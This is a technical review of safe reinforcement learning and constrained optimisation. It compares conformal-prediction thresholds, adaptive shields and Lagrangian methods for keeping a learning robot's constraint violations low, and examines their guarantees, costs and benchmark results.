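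Because of the imaginary record, the agent needs more calibration records the further its policy moves from the safe one. Suppose α is 5% and none of the recorded actions caused a violation. If the agent keeps the safe policy, all weights are equal and 19 records are enough, as in split conformal prediction. In the route example with β = 2, the largest weight is 4, so the agent needs about 4 × 19 = 76 records. To switch fully to the new policy, it needs about 228. Any violations in the records would raise these numbers.

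### What the theorem adds to α

Conformal policy control gives a guarantee for the next action, which ACI does not. If the largest possible loss is B, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · s.

Here s measures stability as the average change in the chosen β, as a fraction of its value, if a different record were left out of the data. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and s = 0.1, the bound is 0.28 instead of 0.2. A small calibration set tends to make s larger because each record has more influence on β.

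The theorem requires the safe policy to meet the target and every policy to give some probability to the same actions. It also requires exact weights, which involve a sum over every order in which the records could have arrived, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders for 20 records. The experiments instead treat the records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies and estimate the largest weight from a sample. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the reported results, although the method kept risk under control in all of them.

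The method also assumes that the situations the agent faces come from the same distribution whichever policy it follows, which makes it hard to use on a robot. The assumption holds for questions sent to a chatbot, but a robot's next position depends on its last action. The designer could treat a whole run as one action, but the probability ratios between the new policy and the safe policy would then multiply across steps. If each action taken is 5% more likely under the new policy than under the safe one, the ratio over 300 steps is about 2.3 million, which is too large a weight for any realistic calibration set to support.

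### When caution improves the search

Prinster and colleagues tested conformal policy control on a search for high-scoring sequences of 32 symbols, a stand-in for designing proteins. A sequence scores well if it contains certain patterns, but any forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols makes the whole sequence infeasible. A small language model proposed sequences and learned from their scores over 20 rounds. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control kept it near the chosen target, and with targets above 60% the search did slightly better than without control, probably because it used fewer evaluations on sequences that could not score.

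This is evidence that an agent with too little caution loses trials to failure. But the gain was small, and it came at targets that allow more than six in ten proposals to fail, which is too many for a robot. The search also began with about 100,000 scored sequences from a genetic algorithm, which served as training data for the safe policy. Both versions started from these data, so they don't bias the comparison, but they make any later saving a smaller part of the total.

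The second test was active learning, in which a model chooses which records to have labelled. The three datasets covered robot arm geometry, aircraft wing noise and medical care use. The method controlled the share of infeasible records at a target of 20%, and the model sometimes had a lower final test error than without control.

Part of this benefit came from the experiment's design, because infeasible records had noisier labels and avoiding them improved the training data. The learner started with only 48 records, about ten of them for calibration. With ten equally weighted records and no violations, a 20% target lets the new policy make an action at most about 2.5 times as likely as before. The limit was therefore tight at first, but the model still learned well.

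In a third test, the agent searched for the highest point of a two-dimensional function while trying to avoid regions that violated a hidden constraint. The target violation rate was 40%. At all three settings of the search's randomness, conformal policy control stayed below the target and a standard method exceeded it. Rewards were similar or slightly better with conformal policy control.

These are optimisation and data-selection tasks, and none involves physical equipment, even the one that uses a robot-arm dataset. They also compare a calibrated limit with no limit. A fixed β might have done just as well with the right value known in advance, but finding that value means trying several and measuring the violations under each. Prinster and colleagues' main argument for calibration is that it avoids those trials. This seems a stronger case than the small improvements in the search itself,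 though their experiments don't count how many trials it saves.

### An adaptive limit inside a planner

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) compares adaptive and fixed thresholds inside a learning algorithm. The agent can't observe the exact state of its surroundings, so it plans with a probability distribution over possible states. Before each action, it simulates many possible futures in a search tree. A neural network guides the search by predicting the reward, the best action and the probability that the run will end in failure. The network then trains on the search results, and the cycle repeats. The user sets a limit on the probability of failure over a whole run.

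In one task, LightDark, the agent moves along a line and must stop at the origin. It can measure its position accurately only near a light some distance away, so the safe strategy is to go to the light and then come back. In another, an aircraft has to avoid a collision without too many alerts. In the last, the agent has to store carbon dioxide underground without a leak. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

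| Task | Failure limit | Failures: adaptive | Failures: fixed | Reward: adaptive | Reward: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1% | 66% | 13.07 | 27.47 |
| Collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% | −0.74 | −1.00 |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 2.62 | 6.18 |

The difference is very large. The adaptive rule raises its limit when the search examines an action whose predicted failure probability is above the limit, and lowers it slightly when the prediction is below. This is unexpected, because a conformal safety margin does the opposite and becomes stricter after a miss. The "miss" here is only the network's prediction during the search, so ACI's guarantee doesn't cover how often the agent actually fails.

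In addition, the limit always rises enough to allow the action with the lowest predicted failure probability, and the limit that the agent uses to choose actions never falls below the user's target. The adaptive limit is therefore never stricter than the fixed one, but it led to far fewer failures.

Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed limit doesn't respond to the outcomes of the agent's actions. A more specific explanation may be that sometimes no action passes the fixed limit. Their formula then gives every action a score of zero, so the fixed version's choice no longer depends on risk or reward. The adaptive version always has the least risky action available.

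The small step size supports this explanation. It was 0.00001 for these results, so even a thousand predictions in a row above the limit would raise the limit by only about 0.01. The rule that lets the least risky action through can raise the limit much further at once. This rule probably accounts for most of the improvement, and a fixed limit with the same rule might have done as well. In a separate test on LightDark, larger steps loosened the limit faster and led to more failures and higher rewards.

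On sample efficiency, Moss and colleagues compared their agent with its predecessor, BetaZero, which subtracts a penalty for failures from the reward. In the aircraft task, the new agent met the safety target in an earlier round of training. On LightDark, they tried penalties from 10 to 1,000 for BetaZero, and none gave as good a combination of reward and safety as the new agent. As with conformal policy control, the user doesn't have to search for the right setting, which for BetaZero requires a new training run for each setting tried. But comparing rounds of training doesn't give the total number of simulated steps, and all of the failures took place in a simulator.

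### Safe search with a budget of violations

Bayesian optimisation looks for the best setting of something that is expensive to test, such as the temperature and acidity of a chemical reaction. It is simpler than reinforcement learning because one trial doesn't change the starting point of the next. SafeOpt, an earlier method, tries to avoid every unsafe setting, but its guarantee requires a known limit on how irregular the safety function can be. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) drops this requirement and instead allows up to a chosen share α of trials to be unsafe. If the safety measurements are exact, this guarantee holds for any safety function. If they are noisy, it holds with a probability that the user chooses.

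A Gaussian process predicts how safe each setting is, and the optimiser tries a setting only if the prediction is safe by some number of standard deviations. That number is the one that covers a share c of a normal distribution. It is 0 at c = 0, 1.96 at c = 0.95 and infinite at c = 1, when only the settings known in advance to be safe remain. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, restate the update, which in this notation is

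c(t+1) = c(t) + γ(err(t) − a).

This is ACI with a working level of 1 − c, except that err(t) is 1 only if the trial was actually unsafe, so the guarantee applies directly to violations. A robot could use the same idea, but it would need a state it could always return to safely after a violation.

The rate a has to be lower than α, so that the limit holds after exactly T trials and not just in the long run:

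a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − c(1))/γ)/(T − 1).

With 100 trials and α = 0.1, the user accepts ten unsafe trials. If c starts at zero and the step size γ is 1, a is 8.1%. At γ = 0.2 it falls to 4.0%, and at γ = 0.1 it is negative, so the method can't give the guarantee. Part of the violation budget has to stay in reserve, and a threshold that adapts slowly needs a larger reserve. Starting with a high c reduces the reserve but makes the search more cautious at the beginning. Large step sizes are usually undesirable for a robot, but a short search may not work without them.

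The allowed violations save trials only if they help the search find the best setting. A few risky trials can help when that setting lies just beyond a region that the model wrongly predicts to be dangerous, but not when it lies well inside the safe region.

### Caution that uses up trials

Avery and colleagues extend the method to cases where safety depends on a comparison that nobody can observe. For example, a new drug might have to lower a patient's blood pressure at least as much as the standard drug would have, within some tolerance, but no patient gets both drugs at once. Split conformal prediction uses earlier patients who took the standard drug to calibrate an upper bound on how much it would have lowered this patient's blood pressure. The new drug must lower it by at least that bound minus the tolerance.

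The bound can fail too, so its error rate counts toward the violation budget. If the user accepts violations in 5% of cases and the bound fails in 1%, about 4% is left for the search. Four such bounds would leave only about 1%. Bounds with lower error rates use less of the budget but need more calibration data. A 1% error rate takes at least 99 calibration cases, and a 0.25% rate takes at least 399.

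In experiments with a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, most of the violations the method recorded were not real, because it compared each result with a pessimistic bound. Every recorded violation makes the search more cautious, so these false alarms used up the budget. An otherwise identical method that used the true comparison came closer to the allowed violation rate. When the tolerance was small, the search went back to the standard option more often and found worse solutions. This is the locked-in caution that a wide margin can cause, though here the user can relax it by accepting a larger tolerance.

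When the population changes gradually, old calibration data go out of date. To keep the data fresh, Avery and colleagues use the standard option on every other trial, which leaves only half the trials for trying anything new. A robot that regularly drove its old safe route to recalibrate would likewise have fewer runs left for trying new routes.

### What each operation costs to compute

The threshold itself needs very little computation. In the table below, only the safety check and the rejection sampler have to finish before the agent can act.

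| Operation | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| ACI update | every step | one addition and a lookup in a sorted list |
| Safety check | every step, for each candidate action | one model prediction |
| Rejection sampling | every action | a varying number of proposals |
| Multiplier update | after each batch of data | one addition, plus training a cost critic |
| Shield synthesis | once, before training | grows exponentially with the number of variables |

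An adaptive threshold takes about as much computation to run as a fixed one. With a suitable data structure, placing a new score in a sorted list of 15,000 takes about 14 comparisons, while a single prediction by a network with two layers of 64 units, the size that Moss and colleagues used in two of their tasks, takes more than 4,000 multiplications. An adaptive threshold can't save much computation directly, because the robot has to make the same predictions and checks with both. It can help indirectly, because with a narrower margin the filter rejects fewer actions and has to search for a replacement less often. Zhou and colleagues' large savings in time came from their model and solver.

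Conformal policy control uses rejection sampling to draw actions from the constrained policy. The agent draws a proposal from one of the two original policies and accepts it with a probability that corrects for the difference between that policy and the constrained one. In the route example with β = 2, it accepts half the proposals from the new policy and a quarter of those from the safe one, so each action takes an average of two proposals from the new policy or four from the safe one. Proposals from the safe policy work well when β is small, and proposals from the new policy usually work well when β is large, but both can be inefficient in between. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing the two, or using a Markov chain, which needs no global bound but gives only approximate samples in finite time.

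Extra proposals slow down a language model's answer. A robot may have only a few milliseconds to choose an action, and the number of proposals it needs is random. If it accepts a quarter of its proposals and has time for ten, it will have no accepted action about 6% of the time. It then needs a fallback policy, which changes the distribution of its actions and so weakens the guarantee.

Updating a Lagrange multiplier takes as little computation as updating a quantile, but the cost critic behind it is another network to train. After training, a Lagrangian policy needs no safety check. With a shield, most of the computation happens before the agent starts, if the problem is small enough. If the state is fully visible, the shield then needs only a table lookup at each step.

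Tree search takes far more computation, because ConstrainedZero simulates many futures before every action. After training, however, Moss and colleagues could leave out the search and use the network's preferred action with little loss, although nothing then checked that choice. Without the search, the failure rates on the three tasks were 1%, 0% and 6%, compared with 1%, 0% and 5% with it, and the rewards were only slightly lower. The network had learned much of what the search enforces, as Carr and colleagues' agents did with a shield.

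### An experiment that would settle the question

Each experiment so far leaves out at least one part of the comparison needed to tell whether adaptive thresholds save samples. Prinster and colleagues compared a calibrated limit with no limit. Moss and colleagues compared an adaptive limit with a fixed one, but the adaptive version also had a rule for what to do when no action passes. Kushwaha and Biron compared adaptive with fixed margins, but they measured violations after training rather than how much data each version needed.

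A direct test would give every version the same learner, model, starting data and fallback policy, and change only the threshold. One group would use fixed margins of several sizes, and another would use ACI with several step sizes. A third would recalculate the margin from recent errors at a fixed coverage level, because part of ACI's advantage may come from discarding old errors. The task's best route should pass close to the danger, since otherwise the width of the margin would hardly matter.

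The sample count should include the safe starting data, the calibration runs, the steps under the fallback policy, the time lost to resets, and the runs used to choose the fixed margin or the step size. Leaving out these tuning runs would unfairly favor the best fixed margin, since nobody would know in advance which one it was. Experimenters could then compare how many steps each version takes to reach a given reward, among versions with similar numbers of violations.

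The test would need more repetitions than most of the studies above used. If the number of steps varies by 30% from one random seed to the next, detecting a 20% saving with 80% probability takes about 35 seeds for each version. Running that many is easy in a simulator, where the versions with narrow margins can also crash without doing damage.

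## What direct tests against Lagrangian methods show

Two studies tested conformal prediction methods and standard Lagrangian algorithms on the same simulated robot tasks. In *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025) put a conformal shield around an agent already learning with a Lagrangian method. Their experiments, which they extended in a 2026 revision, therefore show what a shield adds to a Lagrangian method, but not which works better alone. Ma and colleagues instead trained the policy with a safety penalty built from conformal error bounds, so their comparison is more direct.

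### A shield for unknown dynamics

Kwon and colleagues consider a robot whose physical properties change from one episode to the next. For example, the pillar robot might carry a heavy load one day and need more room to stop. A Lagrangian policy trained on all loads keeps its cost low only on average, so it may drive too fast with the heavy ones. Kwon and colleagues trained six standard algorithms on one type of robot, first with fixed properties and then with properties that changed every episode. Varying the properties reduced the aggregate return (total reward) from 25.87 to 16.49 and raised the cost from 18.0 to 38.41, even though the algorithms received the properties' true values as inputs.

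Their own method has to work out the properties from the robot's movements. Before training, it fits a few neural networks, called basis functions, to 1,000 recorded episodes with many different settings. During an episode, it predicts the next state as

b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a),

where s is the current state, a is the action and g₁ to g_k are the fixed networks. The weights b₁ to b_k come from a least-squares fit to the movements seen so far in the episode. With three basis functions there are only three weights to find, so the robot can update them as it drives. The policy also receives the weights as inputs, which lets it drive differently with a heavy load. This technique is known as a function encoder.

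The shield uses these predictions at each step:

1. If the robot is too far from every obstacle to reach one in a single step, carry out the policy's action without further checks.
2. Otherwise, draw several candidate actions from the policy and predict the next state for each.
3. Score each candidate by its predicted clearance minus 2q, where q is a margin from adaptive conformal prediction with a target rate of 2%. The margin counts twice because the prediction can be wrong about both the robot's position and the obstacle's.
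4. Pick at random from the highest-scoring candidates with positive scores. If none is positive, take the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from the pillar and q is 5 centimetres. A candidate with a predicted distance of 62 centimetres has a clearance of 12 centimetres and a score of 2, so it passes. One with a predicted distance of 58 centimetres has a clearance of 8 centimetres and a score of −2, so it fails.

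Kwon and colleagues also add a regulariser to the training objective, which penalises each action roughly in proportion to its share of the expected future cost. For example, a policy might take a wide route 50% of the time, a middle route 30% and a tight route 20%, with expected future costs of 2, 10 and 20. The routes contribute 1, 3 and 4 to a total of 8, so the tight route gets half of the maximum penalty. Because the penalty has a maximum, it doesn't need rescaling for tasks with larger costs, as a Lagrange multiplier often does. However, a dangerous action that the policy rarely takes gets only a small penalty, which Kwon and colleagues regard as useful encouragement to explore.

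The regulariser does not use conformal prediction. In the paper's approximation, it acts like a Lagrange multiplier that varies by state and is largest where the expected cost is low. Any improvement from the full method could therefore come from a better penalty, the conformal shield, or both.

### What the shield adds to PPO-Lagrangian

The tests used the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. Two robots, Point and Car, had to reach goals, press buttons, push an object and drive in circles. In every episode, gravity and other physical properties were scaled by random factors, which ranged from 0.25 to 1.75 in the 2025 version. The six baselines in the revision were two Lagrangian methods (PPO-Lagrangian and reward constrained policy optimization, or RCPO), CPO, a related projection method called CUP, and two versions of Sauté, which gives the agent its remaining safety budget as an input. Each agent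 trained for 2 million steps with a cost limit of zero, and each method was run with three random seeds.

In the 2025 version, the Lagrangian methods earned high returns but had more violations. CPO had few violations but learned little on several tasks. Combining the regulariser and shield gave the lowest violation rates, with a modest loss of return. Each alone also improved on the baselines.

The table below shows the revision's exact figures for PPO-Lagrangian with and without the additions. Each entry gives the average return near the end of training, with the share of steps with a violation in parentheses. The shield chose from ten candidate actions.

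| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | With regulariser | With regulariser and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 18.20 (3.35%) | 16.98 (2.79%) | 18.38 (2.86%) |
| Point-Button | 10.83 (2.94%) | 9.69 (2.44%) | 10.18 (2.87%) |
| Point-Push | 0.24 (1.15%) | 0.36 (0.59%) | 0.20 (0.92%) |
| Point-Circle | 30.90 (13.38%) | 26.07 (2.15%) | 27.34 (2.42%) |
| Car-Goal | 15.85 (3.36%) | 16.41 (3.60%) | 16.87 (3.79%) |
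| Car-Button | 8.62 (3.58%) | 8.11 (3.78%) | 7.62 (3.35%) |
| Car-Push | 0.02 (1.14%) | −0.01 (0.99%) | 0.05 (1.12%) |
| Car-Circle | 11.48 (2.57%) | 11.42 (1.74%) | 10.15 (1.01%) |

The full method had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the eight tasks, but most of the improvement came from the regulariser. Adding the shield to the regulariser raised the violation rate on six tasks and lowered it only on Car-Button and Car-Circle. The shield also raised the return on five tasks, so it may have let the agent act somewhat less cautiously.

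The results were even weaker with RCPO as the starting point. The regulariser and shield together reduced violations on four tasks and increased them on the other four.

Three seeds are too few to be sure of most of these differences. If the ± values in the paper are standard deviations across seeds, only the full method's reduction on Car-Circle is statistically significant at the 95% level. Even the large drop on Point-Circle is uncertain, because PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate there varied widely between seeds.

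The results for 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidates show no consistent pattern, although having more candidates should make it easier for the shield to find a safe one. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors. Picking the highest score from more candidates also increases the selection bias that affects any planner with a poor model. Model quality did affect the results, as the shielded agent received less reward and had more violations when they replaced the function encoder with a transformer, a neural network that reads the sequence of past states and actions.

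### Outside the training conditions

A shield that adapts during the episode should help most when conditions differ from those in training. Kwon and colleagues tested the trained agents with more extreme physical properties and extra obstacles, using 100 episodes per agent. They report these results only as plots. The full method had the best or nearly the best combination of return and safety on every task. The Lagrangian methods kept their high returns but also had high violation rates, and CPO was safe but had low returns.

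They also tested the running robot HalfCheetah with a stricter speed limit than usual and 14 properties that changed every episode, such as friction and the lengths of its body segments. RCPO was given the true values, while the shielded version had to infer them. The shielded version still had a better balance of return and violations, both in the training conditions and in more extreme ones.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng, in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with simulated diabetes patients. They trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals for one patient in each group, then tested them on nine others. The constraint no longer held for the new patients, who spent less time in the healthy glucose range. Adding a shield with a personalised glucose predictor improved the results without retraining.

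A shield can update its predictions, unlike a Lagrangian policy that has finished training. But Kwon and colleagues vary the penalty, the number of candidates and the prediction model, not the rule that sets the margin, so these tests don't show whether the conformal margin is responsible for the shield's results. An adaptive model with a fixed margin might have done as well.

### What the shield costs

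In the revision, the shield made episodes take about 5% to 45% longer, depending on the task. In the 2025 version, the increase over a Lagrangian method was at most 14%, and one task ran slightly faster. The shield adds little overhead because it checks candidates only when the robot is near an obstacle, which happened on 7% to 29% of steps in the revision.

Fitting the basis functions took 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, which adds 1 million steps to the training budget of 2 million. An equal comparison would therefore have let the baselines train for 3 million steps. A real robot would also have to collect those extra steps, and any violations while doing so should count.

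The robot runs without a margin for the first 100 steps of each episode while it collects errors to calibrate one. In a 1,000-step episode, that is a tenth of the steps. Kwon and colleagues argue that errors within an episode are exchangeable because the physical properties stay the same, but they don't account for the dependence between consecutive steps.

### When no candidate passes

Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the long-run violation rate. If α is the target rate and ε is the share of steps on which no action passes the check, the limit is

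α + ε(1 − α).

The shield has no fallback policy that is known to be safe, so every step where no action passes counts as a possible violation in the proof. If an action always passes, the proven limit on the violation rate is the 2% target. If none passes on 10% of steps, the limit is 11.8%. If none passes on any step where the shield checks candidates, which can be 29% of all steps, the limit is about 30%.

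The theorem doesn't guarantee that ε is small, and a poor model makes it larger by widening the margin. The proof also assumes that the shield tries enough candidates to find a safe action whenever one exists. If the policy gives safe actions a combined probability of 5%, ten candidates will miss all of them about 60% of the time. Such a policy is especially likely early in training, when the shield is most important.

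With PPO-Lagrangian as the base, the shielded agent's violation rate was above 2% on five of the eight tasks and reached 3.79% on Car-Goal. The unprotected steps at the start of each episode can't account for all of these violations. If PPO-Lagrangian's own rate of 3.36% applied to a tenth of the steps and 2% to the rest, the total would be about 2.1%. The remaining violations must have come from steps where no candidate passed, a miss rate above the target, or failures of the theorem's other assumptions.

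### Training a policy that can be verified

ReCORS, a method from Ma and colleagues, aims to produce a policy that a learned model can predict well enough to show in advance that the robot will stay safe. It doesn't use a shield. It is an alternative to a Lagrangian penalty during training, and it provides a safety certificate when training ends.

Training starts with runs of random actions, which provide data for a first model of the dynamics. The model puts extra weight on the state variables that affect safety, such as the angle of a pole that must not fall. Then each round of training does the following:

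1. Record new runs with the current policy and use them to improve the model.
2. Train a second network to predict an error margin for each state and action. Its loss favours narrow margins but penalises coverage below the target.
3. Use the model to simulate the policy from a fixed set of starting states, with the margin added around every predicted state.
4. Adjust the policy to earn more reward while keeping these widened predictions out of the forbidden region.

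The second network is necessary because an ordinary conformal margin is computed by sorting and counting errors, so small changes in the policy produce no useful gradient for the learning algorithm. The network's margins change smoothly, so the algorithm can calculate how to adjust the policy to improve safety. The penalty for low coverage uses a Lagrange multiplier. The simulations cover only a few steps at first and more as training progresses.

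The learned margins have no guarantee, so Ma and colleagues calibrate again after training. They record 1,000 runs of the finished policy and measure how far the true state is from the prediction at each time step. These errors give a region around each predicted state, and a starting state passes if none of the regions on its path overlaps the forbidden states. This check is called reachability analysis, and they apply it to 2,000 new starting states.

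Two ways of calibrating a whole run were tested. One divides a 10% error allowance among the time steps, and the other scores each run by its largest weighted error. The two methods gave nearly the same certificates in most cases, and dividing the allowance worked better on one drone task. With 1,000 calibration runs, though, dividing the allowance gives infinite margins for any horizon longer than 100 steps.

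### ReCORS against five baselines

Ma and colleagues used seven environments: a cart that balances a pole, lane following, three drone tasks, and CarGoal and HalfCheetah from Safety Gymnasium. The baselines were five constrained methods: PPO-Lagrangian, PCPO, CRPO, P3O and RESPO. They ran each method with ten seeds.

On the cart-pole task, ReCORS had a high certified probability of safety for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the baselines had a useful certificate beyond 20 steps (1 second). On two of the drone tasks, RESPO and CRPO had certificates for as many steps as ReCORS, but only because their drones stayed almost still and earned almost no reward.

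CRPO and PPO-Lagrangian both earned more reward than ReCORS on HalfCheetah, but CRPO had the worst safety there, and PPO-Lagrangian's certificate was much weaker than ReCORS's. On the 2D drone task, ReCORS was better on both reward and safety. Ma and colleagues report that every baseline that earned more than ReCORS on a task had poor safety.

A safe policy can get a weak certificate if the learned model can't predict its path precisely enough. ReCORS trains its policies to be predictable and the baselines don't, so comparing certificate lengths favors ReCORS. The share of steps with a violation in long simulated runs is a fairer comparison. On that measure, ReCORS was far better than the baselines on some tasks and about as good as the best one on the rest. Where a baseline matched it on violations, that baseline earned much less reward.

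The training budgets ranged from 60,000 steps for lane following to 9 million for CarGoal and HalfCheetah. The calibration runs add little to a budget of 9 million steps, but 1,000 runs of 50 steps would nearly double the lane-following budget. Checking the 2,000 starting states requires no further runs because it uses only the learned model.

### What the certificate can say

If a fraction v of N starting states passes, Ma and colleagues' lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

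(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

The square root accounts for chance in the sampling of starting states. The error allowance for a run is α, and δ is the chance that the sample is misleading. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000, the square root is about 0.03, so even if every starting state passes, the bound is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%.

So the best possible certificate in these experiments still allows a violation in one run out of six. Checking more starting states would help only a little, since the bound can't exceed 85.5% with these values of α and δ. A 99% certificate would need much stricter settings. With α and δ both at 0.2%, for example, it would need at least 499 calibration runs and about 95,000 starting states, all of which would have to pass.

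The theorem also assumes that the conformal regions cover the true path with probability at least 1 − α from each starting state. Split conformal prediction provides this coverage only on average over starting states.

The proof needs only a small repair. Let p be the true share of starting states that pass. At most a fraction α of all runs leave their regions, so even if all of those runs start from passing states, at least p − α of all runs start from a passing state and stay safe. The original bound is p(1 − α). At p = 0.97 and α = 0.1, the repaired and original bounds are 87.0% and 87.3%, so the false assumption hardly matters. At p = 0.5 and the same α, they are 40% and 45%. Both bounds leave out the factor 1 − δ, which is better treated as confidence in the certificate than as part of the probability of a safe run.

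A much simpler way to certify a finished policy is to count how many of the 1,000 calibration runs contain a violation, since these are real runs in the test environment. If none does, the probability of a safe run over the same horizon is at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence. Counting requires no model or conformal prediction, and it works equally well for a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian. It also gives a far stronger certificate of average safety than conformal reachability does. Conformal reachability is still useful for training, because it signals danger to the policy before any violation occurs. It can also show which starting states are risky according to the model.

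### How fair the comparisons are

Kwon and colleagues made some choices that favour the baselines. They gave the baselines the true physical properties, which the shielded agent had to infer. They also tried several learning rates for the Lagrange multiplier and kept the one with the best trade-off, 0.035. Most other settings were library defaults.

The cost limit of zero probably hurts the baselines more. Cost can't be negative, so it never falls below the limit, and the penalty multiplier can't decrease even when the agent becomes too cautious. CPO has a different problem, which Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) explain with an example in *SB-TRPO*. A robot can reach its goal only through a narrow gap, and it sometimes hits the side. When CPO's policy is over the limit, its updates ignore reward and cut cost as fast as possible. The robot may then avoid the gap altogether and never learn to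 steer through it. CPO's low returns in Kwon and colleagues' tests fit this explanation.

Wagner and colleagues nevertheless defend a zero limit for tasks where any violation is a disaster. They note that most earlier work on Safety Gymnasium allows a cost of 25 per episode. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, that limit allows violations in 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode, close to the 2% that Kwon and colleagues' shield is designed to allow. A test with a limit of 20 would have given the Lagrangian methods the same target as the shield.

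But the zero limit doesn't explain all of the baselines' violations. *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that PPO-Lagrangian and a similar algorithm stayed above the cost limit on its tasks. PPO versions of Sauté exceeded the limit by less, but still often. Spoor and colleagues' agents stayed closer to their limits with the ordinary multiplier, but they trained for 35 million steps.

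Training time may be one reason for the difference. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 500 million steps, 250 times the 2 million that Kwon and colleagues used. With a limit of 25 and settings tuned for each method, no safe reinforcement-learning method was best on every task. Training for 2 million steps is more realistic for a robot that learns in the real world, but it only shows how Lagrangian methods perform early in training.

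Tomilin and colleagues also measured how the number of seeds affects the uncertainty of the results. Confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they used ten. Three seeds are too few because, by the usual formula, the 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average, compared with 1.2 for five seeds and 0.7 for ten. Ma and colleagues' results are more reliable in this respect because they used ten seeds.

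Another objection is that Lagrangian methods limit average cost, while Ma and colleagues judge them by the probability that a whole run stays safe. This difference matters less in environments where an episode ends at the first violation, because each run has a cost of either 0 or 1 and the expected cost, apart from discounting, is the probability of a violation. The two constraints differ on CarGoal and HalfCheetah, where a run can continue after a violation and add more cost.

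Both studies took place entirely in simulation, where violations do no harm, so neither could show a shield's main benefit.

### The missing shields

Neither study includes a shield computed from a model of the environment, like Alshiekh and colleagues' shield for the water tank. Computing one would be impractical for CarGoal, where the agent observes 72 variables. But lane following has only three state variables, so a grid with 100 values for each would have a million states, and Ma and colleagues' simulator uses known equations for the car's motion. Comparison with a shield built from those equations would show how much safety and reward a robot loses by having to learn its model.

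Newer shields can adapt without conformal prediction. Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, start with an approximate model and make the shield more cautious where the model doesn't match the robot's behaviour. In their tests, a real wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 2, learned safely with little human intervention. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let experts write a shield with unknown physical parameters, which the system estimates as it runs. They combine formal proofs with statistical inference to give a probabilistic guarantee for the whole system.

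Either of these would be a stronger test for Kwon and colleagues' shield than a Lagrangian method, because they also adjust to unknown dynamics while the robot is running. Comparing them with the shield on the same robot, with the same starting data, could show whether a conformal margin allows more reward than a margin based on a physical model at the same violation rate.
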